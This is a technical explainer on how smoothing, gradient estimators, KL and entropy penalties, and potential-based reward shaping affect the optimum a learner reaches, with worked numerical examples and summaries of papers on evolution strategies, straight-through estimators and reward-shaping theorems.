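Annealing is a compromise that starts with wide noise and narrows it during training. The final objective is close to the original one, but by then the search may be on the wrong peak. With σ = 1, the two peaks merge into one with its top near 1.4, and a search from any starting point climbs there. As the noise narrows, the search stays in the wide interval, which still has its own local peak. Starting with σ = 0.3 helps only if the search begins to the left of about 0.5, where the slope leads to the narrow peak. Annealing works when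 the highest hill under wide noise also contains the original optimum, which usually can't be checked in advance.

Sometimes the wide peak is the better choice. If rounding or later fine-tuning will shift x by about 0.3 after training, the smoothed reward better predicts the model's final reward, and it is higher at the wide peak (0.54) than at the narrow one (0.13). *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which training a small network on a smoothed reward made it more robust to changes in its parameters.

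### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies smooth a reward over all of a model's parameters at once. In each round, the algorithm makes N copies of the model, adds random noise σεᵢ to the parameters θ of copy i, and measures that copy's reward Rᵢ. The gradient estimate is

(1/Nσ) Σᵢ Rᵢ εᵢ

so the parameters move towards the noise that earned high rewards. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, note that the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed reward. In practice, they and Qiu and colleagues first rescale the rewards in each round to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

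How far this gradient differs from the ordinary one depends on the noise and the size of the model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a model with d parameters the two converge if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d and the reward is smooth near the current parameters. For cubic functions, the difference can grow in proportion to σ²d. With 7 billion parameters, 1/√d is about 0.000012, whereas Qiu and colleagues used σ = 0.001 or more on a model of that size. The theorem describes a limit, not an exact threshold for a single model, but the noise in these runs was probably large enough to smooth the reward noticeably. Their copies also always chose the most likely next word, which makes the reward a step function of the parameters, so with very small noise its gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

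Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression equal to a target. They used only 30 noisy copies per round and gave every method the same number of training evaluations. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 55.1% under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and at most 54.2% under GRPO. A model with half a billion parameters reached 14.4%, while neither reinforcement-learning method got it above 0.5%.

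Later work found a smaller advantage for evolution strategies, or none. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison with the same evolution-strategies code but a different GRPO implementation. Evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO but remained behind. Sarkar and colleagues found that evolution strategies beat GRPO on Countdown with a recurrent model, 35% to 23% with the same hardware and time, but that the two methods performed similarly on Qwen models. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect the choice of baseline and model.

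GRPO and evolution strategies seem to produce different models. Ba and colleagues gave both methods about the same amount of computation and measured how often at least one of several sampled answers was correct. On average, GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more, but evolution strategies did better with 16 or 32 answers. After training on grade-school mathematics, GRPO did worse than the untrained model at both larger sample sizes in 15 of 18 comparisons.

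Researchers disagree about how much evolution strategies make models forget. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a finding that they cause more forgetting than GRPO in small models. The original researchers attributed this to larger and less sparse parameter changes. Ba and colleagues found that a small share of the larger changes accounted for the gains, and that models mostly kept skills outside the training task under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets.

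The preference for wide peaks may not explain all these differences. Qiu and colleagues propose that smoothing helps because the reward of a large model is jagged, but acknowledge that direct evidence is missing. Ba and colleagues suggest instead that the noisy copies solve different problems, and so together solve more of them. None of these experiments compares the optimum of the smoothed reward with that of the original.

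Evolution strategies are most clearly useful where ordinary gradients are unavailable or awkward to compute. Sarkar and colleagues used them to train a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers. Its test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer of the same depth and width trained by gradient descent. However, the largest run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies evolution strategies to a reward that depends on how a model's direct answer relates to a separate "meta answer".

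### Temperature relaxations

Gumbel-softmax smooths a choice inside the model. To draw one of several options with probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on, a program can add independent noise gₖ from the Gumbel distribution to each log pₖ and pick the largest total. This gives an exact sample, but picking the largest is a step with no useful gradient. Gumbel-softmax instead gives option k a weight proportional to

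exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ)

where τ is the temperature. At low temperatures, nearly all the weight falls on one option. At high temperatures, the result is a blend.

A blend of options can score well even when no single option does. Suppose a model must choose x = 0 or x = 1, and the loss is (x − 0.45)². Always choosing 0 is best, with a loss of 0.2025. But with τ = 1, the relaxed loss is lowest when the model gives x = 1 a probability of about 0.38, because many of the blends then lie close to 0.45. If the trained model then draws 0 or 1 with these probabilities instead of using a blend, its expected loss is 0.24. Taking the more likely option would give the right answer here, but may not in other problems.

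Lowering the temperature brings the relaxed loss closer to the original, but it makes the gradient tiny for most draws and large for a few. Annealing the temperature therefore has the same weakness as annealing the noise. Still, *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach, 2020) cites the relaxation's successful use in training large networks with binary units.

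### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator avoids blends and keeps the original score. Let p(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ produces output y, and let f(y) be the score of that output. As in the digit example, the gradient of the expected score is the sum of f(y) ∇p(y) over all outputs. A language model has far too many outputs to compute this sum directly. But ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), so

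∇E[f(y)] = Σ p(y) f(y) ∇log p(y) = E[f(y) ∇log p(y)]

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so training can draw an output y, compute its score f(y), and use f(y) ∇log p(y) as the gradient estimate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over draws equals the gradient of the expected score. If the model can give any output probability 1, the highest expected score equals the score of the best single output, so maximizing the expected score doesn't change the optimum. Evolution strategies follow from the same identity, with noisy parameters in place of outputs.

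The disadvantage is high variance. Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of giving the right answer, and gives that answer with probability 0.01. It earns a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The true gradient of the expected reward is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The estimate from a single draw is 0.99 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise, so its standard deviation is about ten times the gradient. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the gradient would require averaging about 9,900 draws.

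Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the true gradient unchanged but raises the standard deviation of the estimate from about 0.1 to about 10. Subtracting a constant baseline b from the reward reverses this without adding bias, because the average of b ∇log p(y) is b times the gradient of the total probability, and that gradient is zero since the total is always 1. *MuProp* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses a baseline that varies with the sampled output. Subtracting such a baseline can bias the gradient estimate, so the method calculates the average of the subtracted term and adds it back.

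A better baseline does not make rare successes more frequent, so sparse rewards remain a problem. Drawing several outputs per input makes learning more stable, according to Heidelberg University's tutorial, but each output then needs its own score.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator has much less variance, but its gradient is wrong. The forward pass uses the real step function, while the backward pass replaces its derivative with that of a smoother function, often the identity, whose derivative is 1.

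Averaging over noise gives one justification for the identity. Adding uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to 2.3 and then rounding gives 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.3. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) uses this correspondence to choose a noise width for each straight-through rule. But the average loss over the rounded values generally differs from the loss at their average.

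For example, suppose a single weight x, between 0 and 1, is rounded and the loss is (round(x) − 0.3)². Any x below 0.5 is optimal, with a loss of 0.09. Straight-through training uses the gradient 2(round(x) − 0.3), which is −0.6 below 0.5 and 1.4 above it, so x always moves toward 0.5. With small steps, x ends up oscillating around 0.5 and rounds to 1 about 30% of the time, which makes the average loss 0.21. Yang and Aamodt cite work that found such oscillations in real low-precision networks, where they slow training.

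The choice of substitute gradient also matters. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) analysed a two-layer network with step functions between the layers and random Gaussian inputs, where another network of the same form supplies the correct outputs. For a single input, the loss is flat in the first-layer weights. The loss averaged over all inputs has a genuine gradient, because a small change in the weights pushes a few inputs across a step.

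They compared three substitutes for the derivative of the step:

- the identity, with derivative 1 everywhere
- the ReLU, with derivative 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise
- the clipped ReLU, with derivative 1 only between 0 and 1

With the ReLU or clipped ReLU and small enough steps, the true average loss falls throughout training, and the weights converge to a local minimum or a saddle point. The proof assumes unlimited data and first-layer weights that stay away from zero. With the identity, the false gradient generally does not vanish at certain poor local minima. Training can approach such a minimum, but the loss then starts to rise. The false gradient does vanish at the global minimum of this small model, so the proof does not show that the identity drives training away from good solutions.

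Their experiments with deeper networks do show this. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with activations rounded to 2 or 4 bits. The validation accuracies were:

| Network and precision | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 2 bits | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| ResNet-20, 4 bits | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |
| ResNet-20, 2 bits | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |

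Yin and colleagues then continued training the two good 4-bit ResNet-20 solutions with the identity rule. Even with a tiny step size, training loss and validation error rose markedly within 20 epochs. After 200 more epochs at the normal step sizes, the networks were much worse than at the start. The true loss was the same under every rule, so the identity rule's false gradient caused the decline.

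### When a gradient error moves the solution

A one-parameter example shows why a persistent gradient error matters. Take the loss θ²/2, which has its minimum at θ = 0 and gradient θ. If every computed gradient has a constant error b, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(θₜ + b)

and training settles at θ = −b. With b = 0.5, step size 0.1 and a start at θ = 2, the parameter gets within 0.02 of the right answer after 15 steps. It then moves past it and settles at −0.5, where the loss is 0.125. The updates shrink to zero, so training appears to have converged normally.

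The error in effect replaces the objective with θ²/2 + bθ. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for strongly convex losses in *Stable but Wrong*. If the gradient error approaches a constant b and the step size is suitable, training converges to the point where the true gradient is −b. More steps do not help, and neither does averaging more samples if they all share the error.

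Some gradient estimates are biased at any finite sample size but approach the true gradient as the sample grows. Chen and Luss (2018) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* that training with these estimates converges at rates similar to those for unbiased ones, given large enough samples. Their motivating case is a neural network on a graph, where sampling some of each node's neighbours takes much less computation than using all of them. A straight-through gradient, however, generally stays biased even with unlimited samples, because it comes from a false derivative.

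That bias can disappear at the solution. In the squared-error network that Yin and colleagues analysed, each example's false gradient is multiplied by the prediction error, so if the network fits every example exactly, all these gradients are zero, whichever substitute derivative is used. Shekhovtsov and colleagues similarly argue that a biased estimator no longer matters once a model reaches 100% training accuracy. They also derive the straight-through rule as an approximation for networks with noise before each step function. One condition for their approximations to be reasonable is that flipping a single unit has only a small effect on the next layer. The bias is a greater risk in small or heavily rounded networks that cannot fit every training example.

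### Bias against variance in practice

Gu and colleagues compared the estimators on networks with random binary units. One task was to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, and the other was to model whole digits. MuProp, their own estimator, is unbiased and uses ordinary backpropagation through a network of average values to build its baseline. The test losses, where lower is better, were:

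| Task and number of hidden layers | Score-function with variance reduction | Straight-through | Best MuProp variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half of a digit, 2 layers | 63.2 | 56.1 | 56.7 |
| Lower half of a digit, 3 layers | 100.6 | 54.4 | 57.2 |
| Whole digits, 1 layer | 113.5 | 129.4 | 113.1 |
| Whole digits, 3 layers | 97.5 | 116.7 | 98.6 |

An unbiased gradient therefore did not guarantee a better model within a realistic training run. The noise of the score-function estimator did more harm than the bias of the straight-through estimator on the first task, but less on the second.

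Yang and Aamodt combine a straight-through gradient with direct measurements of the loss. Their method, FOGZO, first computes the straight-through direction and mixes in a little random noise to get a direction v. It then measures the loss of the rounded network a short distance ε either way along v and uses the gradient estimate

v × (L(θ + εv) − L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

If the straight-through direction points uphill, the difference in losses reverses it. If the loss hardly changes along v, the step is small. The random part lets the search improve when the straight-through direction is useless. In deep networks, the correction requires two extra forward passes per update.

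With one fixed rounding scale and 2-bit weights, FOGZO raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer on a 100-class image task from 62.72% to 70.06%. A ResNet-18 improved only from 79.92% to 80.42%. When each layer could learn its own scale, as in stronger existing methods, FOGZO changed the transformer's accuracy from 72.76% to 72.92%, well within the variation between runs. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, ResNet-18 accuracy fell slightly, from 66.51% to 66.13%. Learning the rounding scale therefore helped the transformer more than correcting the gradient did.

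The extra passes also take time. Yang and Aamodt trained a small language model for 3.7 hours with each method, though the FOGZO run used FOGZO only for the last 30% of updates. That run reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 37.93, compared with 38.25 for straight-through training, which processed more data in the same time. When they trained for 3.3 hours and used FOGZO for the last 10% of updates, the difference was only 0.02.

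### Entropy and KL penalties

A penalty changes the optimum even when the gradient is exact. A common one keeps a policy π close to a reference policy π₀, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The training objective is

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for output y and β is the penalty weight. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

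To find the optimum, define a new policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the training objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*. If the model class contains π*, the optimum is therefore the reference policy "tilted" towards high rewards, with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

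Suppose the reference gives the right answer with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for anything else. Without a penalty, the optimum gives the right answer every time. With one, the odds of the right answer are multiplied by exp(1/β):

| Penalty weight β | Probability of the right answer at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.23 |

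At β = 1, a perfectly trained model is still wrong 77% of the time. The optimum depends on the starting probability as well as the weight. If the reference model gives the right answer once in a million tries, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives it about 2% of the time. A penalty that is harmless on familiar problems can therefore prevent a model from learning to solve rare or difficult ones reliably.

An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability, is the same penalty with a uniform reference. With one right answer among a million possible outputs and β = 0.1, the optimal policy also gives the right answer about 2% of the time. Practitioners often add this bonus to keep a policy exploring. Reducing it to zero during training restores the original objective, though the search may still stop at a poor local optimum.

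The same tilt can be useful when the reward is flawed. Suppose a good answer has reference probability 0.1 and reward 0.9, while a nonsense string has reference probability one in a billion and reward 1. Without the penalty, the optimum is to always output the nonsense. With it, the good answer is about 4,500 times as likely as the nonsense at β = 0.01, but the nonsense is about five times as likely as the good answer at β = 0.005.

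Qiu and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for matching the length of a short correct answer. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty weight was 0 or 0.01, but higher weights prevented this. Evolution strategies did not produce such strings in these runs, even without a penalty. One evolution strategies setting reached a reward of 0.889 with a KL divergence of 0.27 from the original model, while the GRPO setting with the highest reward reached 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59. These averages come from four runs per setting on one task, but they show that the choice of optimiser can also affect how far a model moves from the original.

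The KL penalty depends only on how probable an output is under the reference model, so it suppresses a rare correct answer as strongly as an equally rare nonsensical one with the same reward.

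## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

An agent moves along a row of four squares, with a goal just past the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right between squares. A step right now gives a net reward of 2 and a step left gives −1, so an agent that shuttles back and forth gains 1 point every two steps. Walking straight to the goal from the first square earns 106. The shuttling agent has earned more than that after 214 steps, and it can continue forever.

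The example comes from Klassen's slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. A simulated bicycle in a 1998 experiment rode in circles for the same reason. The remedy is to give every square a score, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the agent's reward. Here the potentials of the four squares are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9.

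| Move | Original reward | With 3 extra for each step right | With the change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One square left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Last step into the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One step right and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

A step right still earns the bonus, but a step left now subtracts the same amount. Going around the loop therefore lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

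### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ be a function that assigns a fixed number to every state. Potential-based shaping adds the following reward for a move from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in any discounted Markov decision process. This holds for every choice of Φ, even one that is highest far from the goal. Course notes titled *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

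The shortest proof adds up the bonuses along one path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The discounting matches, so the two cancel, and only the ends of the path are left:

total bonus = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies cannot change.

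Ng, Harada and Russell argued through the Bellman equation. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

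Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. With discounting, the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal action value under the shaped reward. Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

Klassen's slides add that the same shift applies to the value of every policy, not only the optimal one. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best shaped return also falls 2 points short of the best original return. So, for a given distribution of starting states, the best policy within a limited model class also stays the same, whereas calibrated surrogate losses can change which model is best within such a class.

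A designer may still be alarmed to see potential-based shaping reward an agent for making no progress. Suppose a state far from the goal has a potential of −100, and γ is 0.99. An agent that stands still there receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point at every step. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that potential-based shaping never rewards an agent for going in circles. The agent gains no advantage from these rewards, because standing still forever earns a discounted total of 100, the same shaping total it would earn by going straight to a goal with potential zero.

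### Why no other bonus is safe in every task

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that no other added reward is guaranteed to be safe. For every other bonus, there is some environment and some original reward for which it does harm. People sometimes misread this as saying that every other bonus always does harm.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a construction modelled on the original proof. Take three states, A, B and C, where C ends the episode. From A, the agent can go straight to C or make a detour through B. Let Δ be the extra bonus that the detour earns:

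Δ = F(A, B) + γF(B, C) − F(A, C)

For a potential-based bonus with zero potential at C, Δ is always zero. For any other bonus, some choice of states makes it non-zero. Shaping then reverses which route is better if the original reward is Δ/2 for the direct step and zero for everything else. If Δ is 3, the direct route is originally worth 1.5 and the detour zero. Shaping adds 3 more to the detour than to the direct route, which puts the detour ahead by 1.5. If Δ is negative, the detour is better before shaping and the direct route is better after.

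In the proof, the task is chosen after the bonus, so a bonus that does not come from a potential may still be harmless in a task the designer already knows. The plain bonus of 3 on the track is an example. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal from the first square is worth about 103 and looping endlessly is worth about 51, so the bonus is harmless. With γ = 0.999, going to the goal is worth about 106 and looping about 501, so the bonus changes the best policy.

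Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of a known environment. A new reward R′ qualifies if one can assign a value Ψ(s) to each state such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the original reward. Ψ then serves as the new optimal value function. This allows a great deal of freedom. For instance, one may lower the reward for any suboptimal action by any amount. But checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would hardly need to train an agent. The potential-based form is narrower, but one can use it without knowing anything about the task.

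A third class of changes falls between these two and requires knowing only the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Adding 5 to the reward for reaching the first state and subtracting 5 from the reward for reaching the second changes no expected return, so Skalse and colleagues count this "redistribution" among the safe changes. It stops being safe if the environment changes so that the first state becomes more likely, because the action then earns extra reward on average.

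Potential-based shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave a policy trained with an entropy bonus unchanged. Doubling every reward doesn't change an ordinary optimal policy, but with an entropy bonus it has the same effect as halving the bonus's weight.

For games with several players, the equivalent of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Lu and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria, even if each player has a different potential, and that no other form of shaping does so in every game. But a game can have several equilibria of very different quality, and the theorem does not establish which one the players reach.

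### Where an episode ends

The proof for endless tasks discards the term γⁿΦ(sₙ). If an episode ends after n steps, the term remains and can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent must choose between two exits worth 10 and 9, with no discounting. The starting state and the better exit have a potential of 0, and the worse exit has a potential of 5. Shaping leaves the better exit's return at 10 but raises the worse exit's to 14, so the optimal policy now takes the worse exit.

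*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) analysed this problem. The standard solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The agent can still gain 5 for entering the corridor that leads to the worse exit, but it then loses 5 on leaving, so the exit is worth 9 again.

On the track, giving the goal a potential of 9 did no harm because every finished episode ended in the same place and there was no discounting. With discounting, giving every exit the same potential can still change the best policy. If γ = 0.9, and one exit pays 5 on the first step while another pays 10 on the fifth, their discounted values are 5 and 6.6, so the far exit is better. A potential of 10 at both exits adds 9 to the near one and only 5.9 to the far one, which makes the near exit better, with a total of 14 against 12.5.

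Adding a constant to every reward can cause the same problem. In a task that never ends, an extra c at each step is equivalent to a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. In a task that ends, the extra reward makes longer episodes more attractive. On the track, adding 2 to every step turns the penalty of 1 into a reward of 1, and the agent again has no reason to finish.

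Time limits also count as endings. If training cuts off every episode after 50 steps and the last state keeps its potential, an agent can do well by walking to the state with the highest potential and waiting there. Bahrpeyma points out that a learned potential will not automatically be zero at the end of an episode, so the programmer has to set it to zero.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn the potential from a model's judgments of which of two images is closer to the goal. They set the potential to zero in terminal states and cap it at 0.9 elsewhere, below the goal reward of 1. The theorem does not require the cap. But suppose the state next to the goal had a potential of 1.5, with γ = 0.99. The final step would give a reward of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while standing still would give −0.015 per step. Finishing is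 still better, because standing still forever gives a discounted total of −1.5, but a learner has to look many steps ahead to find that out.

### Discount factors and changing potentials

The γ in the bonus must be the same γ that the learner uses to discount its rewards. Leaving it out is an easy mistake, since "new potential minus old potential" looks like the natural formula. With a discounting learner, the terms then no longer cancel, and the total bonus over an endless path is

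−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

The second part rewards the agent for spending time in states with a high potential. Suppose γ is 0.99, the state next to the goal has a potential of 100, the goal has a potential of zero, and the reward for reaching the goal is 50. Under the mistaken formula, finishing gives 50 − 100 = −50 and waiting gives 0, so the agent waits. Under the correct formula, finishing still gives −50, but waiting forever gives −1 per step, a discounted total of −100, so the agent finishes.

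A designer may also want to improve the potential during training. Earlier proofs assumed that a state's potential stays fixed, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, observe. Suppose a state has a potential of 5 when the agent arrives, and an update lowers it to 2 before the agent leaves. If the agent pays back the current potential, it keeps 3 points that it should have returned. Devlin and Kudenko's bonus avoids this by using the potential at the time of each arrival:

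F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The agent pays back exactly what it received, and the sum collapses as before.

Many learners store past steps in a buffer and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the bonuses stored with those steps. Replacing only the arrival term with a newer potential breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both terms with the current potential, as Müller and Kudenko do, gives a valid fixed-potential bonus at each moment. The learner then trains on a series of different problems with the same optimum, but the theorem does not determine how well it adapts to the changes.

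A potential that depends on the policy is riskier, because the proof requires the leftover −Φ(s₀) to be the same for every policy being compared. For any bonus, if Φ(s) is defined as minus the expected total discounted bonus that the current policy collects from s onwards, then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the original bonus on average. Even the plain bonus of 3 on the track fits the formula, provided there is some discounting to keep the totals finite. The leftover is then the total bonus that the policy collects, which is largest for a policy that loops.

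### Turning advice into a potential

People usually think of guidance for an agent in terms of actions, such as "move right or down", which may be hard to express as a score for each state. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action, with the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The discounted bonuses now sum to −Φ(s, a), which depends on the first action. Suppose the true values of left and right are 10 and 12, and their potentials are 0 and 5. The shaped values are then 10 and 7, so an agent that picks the larger one goes left, even though right is better. To choose correctly, it has to add the potentials back before comparing the values.

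In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice into such a potential automatically, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. An expert supplies any reward they like for each action. While the agent learns its main task, it also learns a second value function Φ from the negative of the expert's reward, and it uses the changing estimates of Φ as the potential. Once Φ has settled, the bonus equals the expert's reward on average. They also argued that the leftover is the initial value Φ₀(s, a), so if Φ starts at zero, the agent would have nothing to add back and the advice would leave the best policy unchanged.

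The first test was a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice worth 1 point for every move right or down. When the advice was added directly to the reward, the agent found a loop and got worse over time. When the advice was given through the learned potential, the agent learned much faster than it did without advice. The method also did best on cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in 50 runs of 100 episodes.

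The two claims for the method contradict each other. If the bonus matches arbitrary advice on average, bad advice must be able to change the best policy, by the converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, identified the error. The leftover term is Φ₀ only for the first state and action the agent ever visits. At a later time t, it is Φₜ, the current estimate, which by then contains the advice.

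They tested this on a 2-by-2 grid with a discount factor of 0.3, where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and a bad expert gives a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, stepping in is worth 1. Stepping away and coming back forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, if the agent counts the expert's rewards. In 50 runs, the 2015 method did not settle on the best policy, and more exploration did not help. The agent found the best policy when it added Φₜ back before choosing its actions.

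With this correction, an agent advised by a good expert, who rewarded moves towards the goal, learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that good advice makes Φ more and more negative. The agent learned from bonuses based on earlier, less negative values but adds back the latest one, so the correction discourages the advised actions. Even if Φ had stopped changing, adding it back would just cancel the advice.

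Their remedy, called policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the original reward and Φ from the advice, and it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero over a set number of episodes. After that, the agent learns from the original objective alone, and the usual conditions for reaching the best policy apply. In their experiments, the agent recovered from the bad expert on the small grid and learned faster with good advice on the large grid and on cart-pole. But they chose how long the advice lasted according to its quality. On the small grid, ξ fell to zero over 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance, and bad advice that lasts too long wastes training time.

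### Curiosity bonuses that the agent pays back

Curiosity bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They depend on what the agent has already seen, so they rarely take the form of a fixed potential, and they can change the best policy. Bahrpeyma's survey covers several methods from Forbes and co-workers (2024 and 2025) that are meant to encourage exploration without changing the best policy.

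Potential-based intrinsic motivation adds the bonuses as usual, then subtracts their expected total at the last step of the episode. With discounting, the amount subtracted for each bonus must grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step after the bonus. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the first step requires subtracting about 2.7 after 100 steps, but about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. A penalty that large may make learning very difficult.

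Generalized reward matching lets the designer spread the subtractions that cancel the bonuses over the episode. Each bonus must be fully cancelled by the end, and no subtraction may come before the bonus it cancels. The discounted total of bonuses and subtractions is then zero for every possible episode, so no policy can gain from the curiosity bonuses. Both methods need episodes that end, and the first also assumes that a bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions.

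A third method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, works without a fixed end. The agent estimates the value of the original reward and of the bonuses separately. When an action looks worse than average on the original reward, the method reduces the bonus just enough to keep that action worse overall, and it makes the opposite correction for better actions. According to Bahrpeyma, this kept the benefit of a curiosity bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very sparse rewards, where the earlier corrections did no better than learning without a bonus. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and the corrections are only as accurate as the agent's value estimates.

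Lidayan and co-workers (2025) define the potential over everything the agent has experienced. In a maze with 100 rooms, for example, the potential could be the number of rooms the agent has ever entered during training. This number never falls and cannot exceed 100, so the agent eventually runs out of new rooms to be rewarded for. They prove that for any potential that is bounded and never falls, the agent's best policy under the shaped reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best original return. This guarantee is weaker than exact invariance and gives no bound on how long this takes.

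### Shaping as a set of starting values

None of these results implies that shaping makes learning faster. The clearest way to see what potential-based shaping does to a learner is a proof by Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003. It concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step:

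Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate. Compare two learners that go through the same experiences. The first receives the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and starts with a table of zeros. The second receives no bonus, but its table entries for each state s start at Φ(s). At the first step, the second learner's table contributes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the expression in brackets, which equals the first learner's bonus. Both tables therefore change by the same amount and still differ by Φ(s), so the same argument applies at every later step.

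The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions based only on the differences between action values in a state. Always taking the highest-valued action, doing so with occasional random moves, and the common softmax rule all meet this condition. Wiewiora concludes that a programmer with a table of values can skip the shaping and set the table's initial values to the potential. The equivalence also explains why the potential must be zero at terminal states. Learners fix the value of those states at zero, and the potential has to match their starting values.

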